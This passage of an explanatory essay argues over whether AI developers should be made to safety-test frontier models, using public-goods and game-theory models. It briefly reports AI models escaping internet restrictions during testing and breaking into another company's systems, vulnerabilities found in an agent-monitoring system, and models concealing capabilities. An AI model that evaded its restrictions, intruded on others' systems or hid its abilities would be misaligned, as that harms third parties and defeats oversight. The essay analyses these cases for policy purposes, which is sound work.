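# Mandatory Safety Testing for AI Developers and the Problem of Firms That Opt Out

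## What industry-wide testing is and who benefits from it

Safety testing looks for ways an AI model could cause serious harm by helping someone build a weapon, breaking into computer systems, or acting against its operator's wishes. It takes place before release and often continues afterward. Testing is industry-wide when it covers every frontier developer, meaning every company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are examples, though each law defines the category in its own way. Anthropic's proposal *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) argues that tests companies choose for themselves are insufficient, and that testing will have to apply to every frontier developer.

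Suppose there are five such companies. Four test their models and fix the problems they find, while the fifth skips testing and puts the money and time into its next release. All five fear an accident serious enough to turn the public against AI or make governments shut the industry down. Such an accident would ruin the fifth company whichever model caused it. Suppose, for illustration, that an untested model has a 2 per cent chance of causing one in a given year, that testing and repair reduce this to 0.5 per cent, and that the five risks are independent. If nobody tests, the chance of at least one accident is about 9.6 per cent. If four companies test, it is about 3.9 per cent. The other companies' testing has therefore cut the fifth company's risk by more than half, and the fifth has spent nothing. Its model now accounts for about half the remaining risk, and if it tested too, the chance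 of an accident would fall to about 2.5 per cent for everybody.

People who think the state is justified in requiring safety tests from a company that opts out disagree about the reason, and the reason affects what the company would have to do.

### What a test involves

Tests for dangerous capabilities take three main forms, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Automated assessments run a model through many tasks with little human supervision. They are broad and repeatable but poor at capturing the back-and-forth of a real attempt at misuse. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and try to draw out the model's worst behaviour. Human uplift trials measure what people achieve when they work with the model. The useful comparison is with what those people could have done without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026)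 criticises red-teaming on this point, because the exercises end as soon as harmful content appears and the reports rarely include a baseline such as ordinary web search. Without that baseline, it is unclear whether a model that recites a step in making a toxin has brought an amateur any closer to making one.

Developers also add safeguards to a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests and filtering its answers, and testers try to break them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder case because they lack most of the safeguards that operate at the point of use. To keep costs down, Anthropic proposed testing in two stages. A fast automated screen would cover a wide area, with more false alarms accepted so that few problems are missed, and only models that raised concern would go on to slower expert testing.

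Outside evaluators do some of this work. Until recently, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), they mostly queried models remotely, so they saw little of the systems in which developers use their own models. In March 2026, one employee of METR, an evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The pilot was small, but a remote test of the model alone could hardly have found them.

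A safety test lowers risk only when somebody acts on the result, by retraining the model, removing a capability from the public version, restricting it to customers whose identity the developer has checked, or holding back the release. Developers' published safety frameworks are supposed to settle that response in advance. In them, developers set thresholds of dangerous capability, commit to tests that show whether a model has crossed one, and specify what happens if it has. But a company can go on testing exactly as before while it loosens what a bad result obliges it to do. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive framework versions and found that 75 per cent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The exact share should be treated with some caution, because a language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded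 independently.

### Terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from economics and moral philosophy.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-excludable | Nobody can feasibly withhold the benefit from those who did not help to produce it | A year without an AI catastrophe is a year without one for the untested developer too |
| Non-rival | One party can enjoy the benefit without leaving less of it for others | A tenth developer can use a published test without wearing it out |
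| Public good | A benefit that is both non-excludable and non-rival | A lower chance of an accident that closes the whole industry |
| Club good | A benefit that is non-rival but that its producers can reserve for members | Three developers keep a private library of attacks that defeat safeguards |
| Free rider | A party that enjoys a shared benefit without bearing a share of its cost | The fifth company in the case above |
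| Forced rider | A party that has to pay for a shared benefit worth less to it than its payment | A small developer pays more for compulsory tests than it would lose in a backlash |
| Externality | A cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party whose action causes it | A hospital loses its records to a criminal who used an untested model |
| Non-participant | A developer that takes no part in a testing or reporting scheme, whether by refusal, exemption or location | A start-up too small for the testing law to cover |
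| Opt-out | A developer's lawful choice not to take part in a scheme | A company declines to sign a voluntary accord |
| Mandate | A legal duty to test or report that a covered developer cannot decline | A statute requires an outside audit every year |
| Assurance problem | Each party would contribute if it were sure that the others would too | Five developers would each delay a launch for testing if none feared that a rival would launch first |
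| Duty of fair play | The claimed moral duty of those who benefit from a cooperative scheme to bear their share of its burdens | The four testing companies tell the fifth that it owes part of the bill |
| Incident regime | Rules on reporting and sharing information about safety failures and near misses | A developer must notify a regulator when an AI agent escapes its test environment |
| Release regime | Rules on what a developer must test, show or have approved before it makes a model available | A developer must file the results of its cyberattack tests before launch |

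### Four benefits, and who can keep them

The economist Paul Samuelson formalised the idea of a public good in 1954, and *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. The paper uses the standard method of sorting goods by whether one country's use leaves less for others and whether others can be kept out. An oil reserve is a private good because both are true. Satellite networks are club goods because owners can keep others out, but one country's use doesn't leave less for the next. Ocean fish are a common good, open to all but exhaustible, and a stable climate is a public good because neither condition applies. The paper likens AI safety to the climate because its benefits cross every border while whoever does the work bears the costs, so a company has reason to let others invest.

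They do not claim that everything called AI safety fits this description. Computing power, research money and skilled people are scarce, and those who control them can withhold them. Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, treated excludability as a matter of degree. That is the better way to look at one company's testing, which produces at least four things that differ in how far the company can keep them to itself.

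Testing lowers the chance of a shared catastrophe, and no developer can withhold that benefit from its rivals or from the public, which receives most of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, and that firms have less reason to invest in safety when a harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If four of five companies test their models, how much the fifth gains depends on how the risks combine. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish problems in which every contribution adds to the total from "weakest link" problems, in which the least careful party sets the level of safety for all. The fifth company benefits greatly from the others' testing if all five models carry comparable risks, but very little if nearly all the danger lies in its own untested model. In the second case, "free rider" is a poor description of the company,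 because the main problem is the danger it poses to everyone else.

**Public trust and an avoided backlash.** This benefit is largely shared across the industry, because outsiders find it hard to tell careful developers from careless ones. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) compares the AI industry with American nuclear power after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when one plant's failure turned the public and regulators against every operator. The operators came to see themselves as "hostages of each other". Trout, who argues for compulsory insurance, works for a company that insures AI systems, though the nuclear history does not depend on either fact. He concedes that AI has had no accident on that scale, so his argument rests on analogy.

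Events in 2026 lend some support to the idea that AI developers share a reputation. During internal testing at OpenAI, models got round their restrictions on internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In September the advocacy group ARI (2026) and a coalition of other organisations cited that summer's incidents in a letter asking US Senate leaders for binding standards on advanced AI in general. House committee leaders then sent questions about security and unintended model behaviour to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Plan Strict New Laws for the Tech Sector*. A developer with a clean record got the same letter as the rest. However, reputation is not wholly shared. Trout observes that users can judge the everyday reliability of consumer products fairly well, and a trusted auditor could help a careful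 firm distinguish itself on more serious risks too.

A group of companies can keep knowledge of how models fail and how to test them to itself, at least for a time. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) relays a report that the three companies had been working together for several weeks. Such a group can decide what a fourth company gets to see. Blomquist and colleagues expect safety knowledge to spread eventually, since researchers in the field have tended to publish early and openly, but they also see why its holders might withhold it. Some safety research, such as work on interpreting a model's inner workings, can also make models more capable. And companies may invest less if they have to share every advance but bear its cost alone. Trout makes a similar point about spillovers, the gains that competitors get from a firm's research. These are reasons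 for compulsion, but equally for subsidies or for a club in which a company gets access to the library of known attacks by contributing to it.

**A better product and lower liability** are benefits that stay with the firm that tested. Its model makes fewer mistakes, customers notice, and fewer people have grounds to sue. Companies would do a good deal of testing for these reasons alone, so a mandate that covered only such tests would change little. Firms gain least from testing for rare and catastrophic events, because the victims are often not customers and the damages could exceed the company's assets. Delay also discourages testing, since a developer that holds back a model for more tests may lose market share to a less cautious rival.

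The free-rider complaint against the fifth company thus rests mainly on the lower risk of catastrophe and the avoided backlash.

### Testing, paying and disclosing

Proposals for "mandatory testing" often combine duties that can be imposed separately. A duty to test requires a developer to examine its models or let someone else do so, while a duty to pay determines who funds the testing. Anthropic's 2024 proposal would have contractors, universities and government agencies all run tests, with more public money for the government's share, so a company could be required to submit to a test that taxpayers fund. A levy could instead make a company contribute to a common testing fund without requiring tests of its own models. Testing can also burden companies in ways other than expense. Charnock and colleagues list staff time, displaced work, the exposure of trade secrets, and the chance that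 evaluators find something legally awkward.

A duty to disclose covers what developers must reveal about the results. Charnock and colleagues describe options ranging from publishing nothing, to stating only that a review took place, to publishing a detailed report. They recommend a detailed public report at least every quarter, with a narrow right for the developer to redact sensitive passages. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) favours an arrangement like financial auditing, in which independent auditors see confidential material and publish only conclusions that outsiders can rely on. A draft federal bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress treats testing and disclosure as separate duties. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would require covered developers to test for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and report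 major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Existing law is patchier. The European Union's code of practice commits its signatories to independent outside evaluation, and Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the state's rules.

The duties to test, to share the results and to help pay for testing each address a different complaint. If the fifth company tested in secret and fixed the problems it found, everyone would be safer, but nobody else would learn from its mistakes or have reason to trust it. If it paid its share into a common fund but tested nothing, the other four could no longer complain about the cost, but the people its model endangers would be no safer.

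### Refusal, exemption and relocation

A developer can be outside a testing scheme for reasons that deserve different judgements. It may refuse to join a voluntary scheme. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six American companies signed in September 2026. A company that declined to sign would have broken no rule. A developer may also be exempt from a binding scheme. Under the framework behind Anthropic's draft bill, as Baker Botts describes it, the rules would reach a company only if it trained very large models and had either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual spending on AI research above $1 billion. A smaller firm would be exempt because the legislature had chosen to leave it out. Finally, a developer may move its work to a country with lighter rules, which Blomquist and colleagues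 call "regulatory flight".

In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that usually tests new models before their release, reportedly did not receive the latest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports, based on unnamed sources, that the reason was a White House request for American authorities to test the models first. Neither company had confirmed this when Kelly wrote. If the account is right, both firms were non-participants in the British scheme but not free riders on testing in general.

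There are three arguments for requiring the fifth company to test. The first is that a mandate solves a collective-action problem in which each developer waits for the others to act. The second is that a company that benefits from a shared effort should, in fairness, do its part. The third is that an untested model exposes other people to a danger they never accepted. A fourth position is that testing should stay voluntary, with the pressure to test coming from reputation, customers, insurers and the developers' own interest in avoiding disaster.

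## The collective-action case for binding every developer

AI developers would all be better off if they all tested their models, but each does better still if the others test and it does not. The collective-action case for a mandate rests on this incentive, which exists even if no company is unusually reckless or selfish. If each company decides alone, the industry may do far less testing than any of its members would like. A rule that binds every developer gives them the industry-wide testing they could not get by acting separately.

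### From public goods to AI companies

Samuelson's 1954 article explains why markets supply public goods badly. Someone who pretends not to care about a city's flood defences still benefits from them at other people's expense, whereas a shopper who pretends not to want bread goes without it. *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) quotes the article as saying that each person has a selfish interest in giving "false signals" about such goods, so no decentralised price system can settle how much of them to produce. If a regulator asked AI developers what industry-wide safety was worth to them and billed them according to their answers, each would have the same reason to name a low figure.

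Mancur Olson, an American economist, extended the point to organised groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that a large group with a common interest usually won't act on it, because each member's effort makes little difference to a result that he will enjoy anyway. Such a group needs compulsion, or some reward that goes only to those who contribute. Small groups are more likely to act, and the frontier AI industry is small on a simple count of companies.

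Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all then worked at OpenAI, applied this reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They treat testing a system and being willing to delay its release as parts of responsible development, and they describe how competition could reduce both. If one company spends less on safety to move faster, its likely position in the race improves and its rivals' positions worsen, so the rivals cut their own safety spending to catch up. The companies end up in roughly the same positions as if they had all been careful, but their systems are more dangerous than any of them wanted.

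Samuelson's free rider holds back because other people's contributions will benefit him, whereas a company in a race cuts corners because a rival might overtake it, and would do so even if it gained nothing from the rival's caution. Askell and colleagues therefore assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though they concede that it may not. They recommend correcting companies' mistaken beliefs about how far their interests conflict, working jointly on safety problems, being more open to oversight, and creating incentives to meet high standards, including legal penalties. They do not conclude that governments should make testing compulsory, and they warn that badly designed regulation can increase risk.

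In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Juvshik, a philosopher then at Clemson University, replied that good intentions would not be enough. He compared the laboratories to subway passengers who all want the trains to run but would each rather not buy a ticket. A laboratory that paused voluntarily would give a free ride to those that carried on, so he argued that a government had to be able to enforce the pause with fines or by shutting experiments down. Advocates of mandatory outside audits now make a similar argument about releases. A developer may see that its new model is dangerous, but if it alone holds the model back, a rival's equally dangerous model will take the market. They conclude that developers will act on bad test results only if all of them are required to.

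### Five firms with the same choice

To use invented figures, suppose testing costs each of the five companies in the earlier example $10 million. Suppose also that each company's testing is worth $4 million to every company in the industry, including itself, because it lowers the chance of a shared catastrophe or backlash. If *k* companies test, each one that tests ends up with 4*k* − 10 million dollars, and each one that doesn't ends up with 4*k* million.

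| Firms that test | Each tester gets | Each non-participant gets | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −6 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 | 20 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 30 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 40 |
| 5 | 10 | – | 50 |

A firm's own testing brings it 4 and costs it 10, so testing leaves it 6 worse off, whatever the others do. If nobody else tests, it gets −6 by testing and 0 by abstaining. If all four others test, it gets 10 by testing and 16 by abstaining. Every firm faces the same figures, so nobody tests and each gets 0, although each would get 10 if all five tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

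A mandate moves all five firms from the top row of the table to the bottom, and each gains 10. If the only alternative were no testing at all, all five would vote for the mandate. Each would most prefer a law that binds only the other four, which would be worth 16 to it. So a company can sincerely lobby for a testing law while declining to test until the law passes. The penalty must also be greater than 6, the amount a firm saves by not testing. With a penalty of 5, the firms would pay it and still not test.

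The argument for a mandate holds if each firm's testing is worth between 2 and 10 to every firm, as it is with the figure of 4. In that range, testing costs a firm more than it gains from its own effort but less than the industry gains as a whole. If testing were worth more than 10 to the firm that did it, each firm would test for its own sake and a mandate would be redundant. If it were worth less than 2 to every firm, five firms that all tested would each get back less than the 10 they had spent, and a mandate would make all of them poorer. An advocate of compulsory testing therefore has to show that a particular test falls in that range, not just that it is related to safety.

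Exempting one firm raises its payoff from 10 to 16 and lowers every other firm's from 10 to 6. The industry loses 10 in total, but the four firms that still test remain better off than with no scheme. If two firms are exempt, the other three get 2 each. If three are exempt, the remaining two get −2 each and could fairly complain that the law had left them worse off than no law would. These figures assume that only particular firms are exempt. A right to opt out that any firm may use is much more damaging, because every firm has the same reason to use it and the industry returns to the top row, where no firm tests.

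### Agreements without an enforcer

The firms might try to reach an agreement before turning to the state. Suppose three of them promise to test, in a deal that lapses if any of them leaves. Each member gets 2, and each of the two outsiders gets 12. A member that left would end the agreement and fall from 2 to 0, so it stays. An outsider that joined would fall from 12 to 6, so it stays out. The agreement holds without enforcement, and the industry gets 30 in total out of a possible 50.

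An agreement among four firms doesn't hold. Each member gets 6. If one leaves, the other three get 2 each by continuing and nothing by giving up, so their threat to stop isn't credible. A member can therefore leave and get 12 instead of 6. An agreement among all five fails for the same reason. A firm that stays gets 10, but one that leaves gets 16 if the other four continue, and 12 even if one of them then leaves too.

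Getting three firms to sign may also be hard. Each would rather be an outsider with 12 than a member with 2, so each has reason to wait for the others to sign.

The test of stability used here comes from the study of cartels. An agreement is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. According to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, the economist Scott Barrett took the test from 1983 work by d'Aspremont and colleagues. Barrett studied environmental treaties, which no outside authority can enforce. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) uses two models. In one, the number of signatories, the terms of the treaty and the conduct of the countries outside it all depend on one another. In the other, the same countries face the choice repeatedly and can renegotiate after a breach. He concluded from both that when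 many countries share a resource, such treaties achieve little more than the countries would have managed separately. VoxEU's article adds that climate negotiations have since borne him out "with depressing regularity".

Barrett's later work is less pessimistic about some problems. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), he proved a version of Olson's conjecture that only a "small" number of parties can sustain full cooperation without an enforcer. But he also found that what counts as "small" depends on the problem, with three countries too many for some problems and 200 few enough for others.

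In the five-firm example, whose figures are not Barrett's, a voluntary agreement keeps more firms when there is less to gain from it. Suppose each firm's testing were worth 6 to every firm instead of 4. Two testers would then cover their costs, so the largest agreement that held would have only two members, and the industry would gain 40 out of a possible 100. If testing were worth only 2.25, all five firms would have to take part for any of them to come out ahead. None could leave without ending the agreement, so all five would stay, for a gain of 1.25 each.

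Unlike Barrett's countries, firms in a single country have a government that can enforce the rule, which is the best reason to think a mandate could achieve what an industry pact cannot. But frontier developers work in several countries. If a national law bound three of the five firms and the other two were abroad, the payoffs would be the same as under the three-firm agreement: 2 for each firm under the law and 12 for each firm outside it. If the law bound only two, it would leave both worse off. Juvshik foresaw that China and Japan could free-ride on American rules, and Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies can relocate fairly easily. A national mandate can therefore solve the problem among domestic firms but leave a similar one among governments, which have no authority above them to settle it.

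### Weakest links and best shots

The argument so far assumes that each firm's testing adds the same amount to everybody's safety, but often it would not. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer examined other ways contributions can combine, and Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer systems, whose reliability depends on the work of many people. Varian uses the example of a walled city under attack. The city's safety may depend on the total effort of all the builders (summation), on the lowest point of its wall (weakest link, as in the problems Blomquist and colleagues describe), or, if it has several walls, on the highest one (best shot).

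Suppose testing still costs each of the five firms 10. In the weakest-link case, every firm gets 20 if all five test and nothing otherwise. In the best-shot case, every firm gets 20 if at least one tests.

| Who tests | Summation | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| One firm | −6 for the tester, 4 for the others | −10 for the tester, 0 for the others | 10 for the tester, 20 for the others |
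| Four firms | 6 for each tester, 16 for the fifth | −10 for each tester, 0 for the fifth | 10 for each tester, 20 for the fifth |
| All five | 10 each | 10 each | 10 each |

Each firm gets 10 under a mandate in all three columns, but the columns differ in what would happen without one. The identical result under a mandate may explain why people argue for one without saying which case they have in mind.

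In the weakest-link case, a firm prefers to test if the other four do, because skipping would lower the result for every firm, including itself, and it would forfeit 10. If even one of the others won't test, a firm that tests loses 10. The firms therefore face an assurance problem, in which "all test" and "nobody tests" are both stable and each firm's decision depends on what it expects the others to do.

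Askell and colleagues give a formula that brings out the contrast. Let *p* be a company's estimate of the chance that the other side will cooperate. The company gains by cooperating if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*,

where *a* is its payoff if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it alone defects, and *d* if both defect. Treat the other four firms as a bloc that either tests or doesn't. In the summation case the left side comes to 16*p* − 6 and the right side to 16*p*, so no amount of trust will make a firm test. In the weakest-link case the condition is 20*p* − 10 > 0, and a firm will test if it thinks the chance that all the others will do so is better than even.

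To meet that requirement, the firm has to be about 84 per cent sure of each of the other four, if they decide independently. With ten firms in the industry, it would have to be about 93 per cent sure of each of the other nine.

Askell and colleagues draw five conditions for cooperation from the formula: high trust (*p*), a large shared gain from cooperating (*a*), little exposure if the other side defects (*b*), little advantage in defecting alone (*c*), and a large shared loss if everybody defects (*d*). A fine lowers the payoffs *c* and *d*. Openness and credible promises raise *p*, so a policy may entirely solve the weakest-link case even if it does nothing for the summation case.

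Varian reaches a similar result by a different argument. He finds that when the parties act in turn and can see what the others have done, the weakest-link problem has only one outcome, the best of those that are stable when they can't see one another's choices. When they can't, the law can help by setting a standard of care and making anyone who falls below it pay for a failure. Other stable outcomes would remain, but a public standard gives everyone the same level to aim for. Liability regardless of fault generally isn't enough to produce the right level of care. If AI testing were a weakest-link problem, a clear standard with reliable verification might secure most of the testing needed, and the penalties could be light.

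Assurance that its rivals will test would still not persuade a firm that gains less from industry-wide testing than it spends on its own tests. Varian shows that the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the reliability of a weakest-link system. Suppose the fifth firm would gain only 6 from an industry in which every firm tests, while the others would each gain 20. After paying for its own tests, the fifth firm would be 4 worse off. A mandate would make it a forced rider, required to contribute more than it gains. Alternatively, each of the other four could pay it a little over 1 to take part and still keep nearly 9.

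Airline security shows how close the two problems can be. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, imagine two airlines that must each decide whether to screen baggage for bombs. Screening costs 95. An airline that doesn't screen has a 10 per cent chance of accepting a bomb that would cost it 1,000. If its rival doesn't screen, there is also a 20 per cent chance that a bomb will arrive in a bag transferred from the rival. (They count only one explosion, assuming a second would add little to the damage.) If the other airline screens, screening saves an expected loss of 100, which is more than it costs. If the other doesn't, screening saves only 80, less than it costs, because the airline may lose its plane to the other's bag anyway. So either both screen, at a cost of 95 each, or neither does, at an expected cost of 280 each.

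The cost of screening determines which problem the airlines face. If it is below 80, each airline screens whatever the other does. Between 80 and 100, each wants to screen only if the other does, so each needs assurance that the other will. Between 100 and 280, neither wants to screen even if the other does, though both would be better off if both did, which is again a prisoner's dilemma. Whether AI developers are free riders or only need assurance that others will test may likewise depend on what the tests cost.

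In an assurance problem, binding some of the parties may be enough. In the airlines' case, if one airline firmly committed, the other would join it. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) studies the smallest group whose switch would lead everyone else to the better outcome, and finds that it is also the cheapest group to win over. In the weakest-link case with five firms, that group has four members. If a law bound only four firms, the fifth would test voluntarily, since it would get 10 by testing and 0 by abstaining. Under the same law in the summation case, the fifth firm would not test and would be 6 better off than if it had.

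Kunreuther and Heal see alternatives to a government order. In their example, a tax of a little more than 15 on any airline that failed to screen would be enough, even though screening costs 95. An industry association could also tell its members to refuse transferred bags from airlines that don't screen. They are more doubtful about liability, since it may be impossible to tell whose bag carried the bomb.

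The best-shot case calls for a different duty. When one firm tests, the industry gets 90 in total, with 10 going to the tester and 20 to each of the other four. Requiring all five to test would reduce the total to 50, because four of them would spend 10 on something they already had. The state should instead ensure that one firm tests and all five split the cost. At 2 each, every firm ends up with 18. Varian's summary of Hirshleifer's results includes the more general point that efficiency in best-shot problems usually requires contributions only from those who can make them most cheaply.

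There is still some case for compulsion, because each firm would prefer that another firm do the testing, although it would test if it were sure that nobody else would. If the firms can't agree on who should go first, and each tests with the probability that leaves the others indifferent between testing and waiting (about 16 per cent), there is a 42 per cent chance that none of them tests. Requiring firms to contribute to the cost of testing would remove their reason to wait.

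### Which AI risks fit which case

The risk of an accident that turns the public against AI is close to a case of summation if the companies' models are about equally dangerous. In the earlier example, testing by the fifth company lowers the industry's total accident risk by about 1.4 percentage points if no other company tests, and by about 1.5 if all the others do. Because the benefit hardly depends on what the others do, the free-rider analysis applies almost unchanged.

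The need for *every* developer to test is less obvious in the summation case. In Varian's version, where extra effort brings diminishing returns, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free-rides. The efficient arrangement also has one party do all the work, but it is the party with the lowest costs. Varian's parties all work on the same system, so one party's effort can replace another's. In AI, a developer that tests its own model does not make another developer's model safer. The case for a rule that covers every developer follows from this fact about AI rather than from the general theory of public goods.

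Deliberate misuse looks more like a weakest-link problem. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can try several models and needs only one that gives it. If four developers have built good safeguards and a fifth has released a comparable model without them, the four developers' safeguards do much less to prevent misuse. Open-weight models make this worse, because nobody can recall a copy that users have already downloaded. The table fits this case imperfectly. The firm that spoils the result in the table loses 20 itself, whereas a successful attack would fall mainly on the public, and the careless developer might lose little. In that case, assurance that its rivals will test would not persuade it to test.

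Harm can also pass from one company to another, as it does between Kunreuther and Heal's airlines. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, no test of Hugging Face's own models would have stopped them. Kunreuther and Heal find that this exposure weakens the incentive to take precautions most in computer networks, where one compromised machine can infect all the rest. With their figures, a precaution is worth 100 to a party whose neighbours are all secure, but only about 13 to one that shares a network with nine unprotected machines, because it will probably suffer the damage anyway.

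Inventing safety tests is a best-shot problem, in which one success is enough for everyone. If one laboratory, university or government institute works out how to detect that a model is concealing its capabilities, for example, and publishes the method, every developer can use it. Five secret versions of the same method would be mostly waste. But each new model has to be tested separately. A sensible law might therefore require every developer to run the tests and charge all of them for developing the methods. Requiring each developer to invent its own tests would bring the expense of a mandate with few of its benefits.

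### Why a firm may want a rule it would not follow alone

Baker and Sunstein (2024), in *The Coordination Value of Regulation*, define "coordination value" as the difference between what an action is worth to someone who takes it alone and what it is worth when everyone has to take it. American agencies carry out cost-benefit analysis before they issue a regulation, and they often estimate a benefit from what individuals would pay for it by themselves. Baker and Sunstein argue that this can give the wrong answer when the benefit depends on how many others take part. They write the value of an action under coordination as its value without coordination plus a term that depends on the number of people who will also act.

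In experiments by Bursztyn and colleagues, TikTok users wanted $59 on average to give up their accounts for a month while everybody else stayed on. The same users would have paid $28 to live in a community where nobody used it. The coordination value is the $87 difference between losing $59 and gaining $28. An agency that looked only at the first figure would get both the size and the direction of a ban's effect wrong, concluding that it would hurt users.

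Baker and Sunstein's definition of coordination value also applies to the five firms, although they write about individuals rather than AI developers. In the summation case, testing is worth −6 to a firm that tests alone and 10 under a universal mandate. The difference of 16 is the coordination value, the benefit the firm receives from the other four. The coordination value is 20 in the weakest-link case and zero in the best-shot case, because there a lone tester already gets 10 and gains nothing when the others repeat its work.

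They also give several reasons why people may value coordination, three of which apply to developers. Acting alone may seem futile, as it does to a firm in the weakest-link case. People may be willing to cooperate only if others do, as more than half of the players are in some laboratory games. People may also care about their standing relative to others. A worker who takes a lower-paid job because it is safer falls behind his neighbours, whereas a safety rule that costs everyone the same leaves his rank unchanged. Similarly, a developer that fears being overtaken may much prefer a universal rule to restraining itself alone, because the rule would also slow its rivals. This may be true even if it cares nothing about the others' safety.

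Two companies' public statements fit this pattern. Askell and colleagues report that Microsoft asked for regulation of facial recognition that would oblige companies, itself included, to invest in reducing the technology's risks. In April 2023 OpenAI wrote that powerful AI systems needed regulation to ensure thorough safety evaluations, and, as Juvshik observes, it kept rolling out GPT-4. A firm in the summation case would do the same, though critics may call it hypocrisy. A firm that neither wanted nor expected regulation would also do the same. Samuelson's false signals can run in either direction, because a company has reason to understate the benefit if it expects to be charged for it and to overstate the benefit if it expects credit for public spirit. Regulators who want to know how much developers value a common rule will need better evidence than developers' own statements.

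Baker and Sunstein offer their idea as a preliminary sketch that needs empirical testing. Coordination value can also be negative, as with a wilderness road that each visitor would enjoy only if the others stayed home. Similarly, a developer that hoped to win customers by being the only one with an outside safety audit would value testing less if the law required it of everyone.

### Assumptions behind the numbers

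The table's most convenient and least realistic assumption is that the firms are identical. Suppose the fifth firm is small, and each firm's testing is worth only 1 to it instead of 4. Under a mandate, it would get 5 in benefits and pay 10. The industry would still gain from including it, since its testing costs 10 and is worth 17 to the five firms together, but the small firm would be a forced rider, made to take part at a loss of 5. A government could compensate it, exempt it, or require it to bear the loss. Justifying mandates on the grounds that everyone gains provides no basis for choosing among these options when a firm loses.

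The table also treats safety as a pure public good that benefits every firm equally. The economist James Buchanan called that definition "highly restrictive" in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*. His objection applies here because part of the benefit of testing stays with the firm that did it.

The costs and benefits are also given in advance, whereas a real regulator would have to estimate them. Askell and colleagues expected this to be difficult. Neither companies nor officials can measure the risk of a complex model well, and officials who misjudge it may regulate too strictly or too loosely. Such errors matter because the case for a mandate holds only for some values of cost and benefit. If tests detect so little that each firm's testing is worth only 1.5 to every firm, five firms that comply each gain 7.5 but spend 10.

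The firms in the table choose once, but real developers release one model after another, and a firm that stops testing this year may find that its rivals stop next year. Suppose the rivals would then stop for good. A firm that keeps testing gets 10 every year, while one that quits gets 16 once and nothing afterwards. Testing is the better choice if the firm values each year's gains at no less than 37.5 per cent of the previous year's, as most businesses would. This is a serious argument for letting a small industry regulate itself, but it depends on rivals being able to see that the firm has stopped and carrying out a threat that would hurt them too. Barrett's repeated model accounts for the difficulty of carrying out such a threat by allowing the parties to renegotiate, and its results for large groups are correspondingly poor. Askell and colleagues add that if AI advances quickly enough,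 developers may in effect choose only once.

Finally, the table covers only the five firms. A binding rule isn't justified just because every firm in an industry would gain from it. Firms would also gain from a rule that fixed their prices, and antitrust law forbids such agreements because customers pay for them. Askell and colleagues make this point with the example of a price war, which is a collective-action problem for the sellers but benefits everyone else. Testing differs from price-fixing in its effect on outsiders, and once their interests are counted, the firms' own gains may not be enough to decide whether a mandate is justified. If each firm's testing were worth only 1 to every firm, the five would lose from a mandate and would be right to oppose it in their own interest. If the same testing spared the public a loss of 100, a government would still have good reason to require it,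 but that reason would no longer be to solve the developers' collective-action problem.

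## Whether receiving a benefit creates a duty to contribute

In the earlier example, when its four rivals test their models, the fifth company is $6 million better off staying out than joining in. That explains why it stays out, but not whether staying out is wrong. Many people would say it is, because the company profits from its rivals' testing without sharing the burden. The duty of fair play generalizes this objection into a principle. If the principle is sound, a mandate would only enforce a duty the company already has.

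### The principle of fair play

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart stated the principle in 1955, while looking for sources of obligation other than promises and consent. When people restrict their own liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise, he argued, they acquire a right that those who have benefited should submit to the same restrictions. John Rawls gave a fuller version in 1964, and Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, examined both. Applied to AI testing, the argument goes like this:

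1. Several developers cooperate under common rules. Each tests its models and relies on the others to do the same.
2. The scheme is just and benefits everyone in it.
3. Taking part costs each developer money, time, or the freedom to release a model when it likes.
4. A developer that stays out can still enjoy the benefits, as long as most of the others take part.
5. The fifth developer has accepted those benefits.
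6. Whoever accepts the benefits of such a scheme has a duty to do its part.
7. The fifth developer therefore has a duty to do its part.

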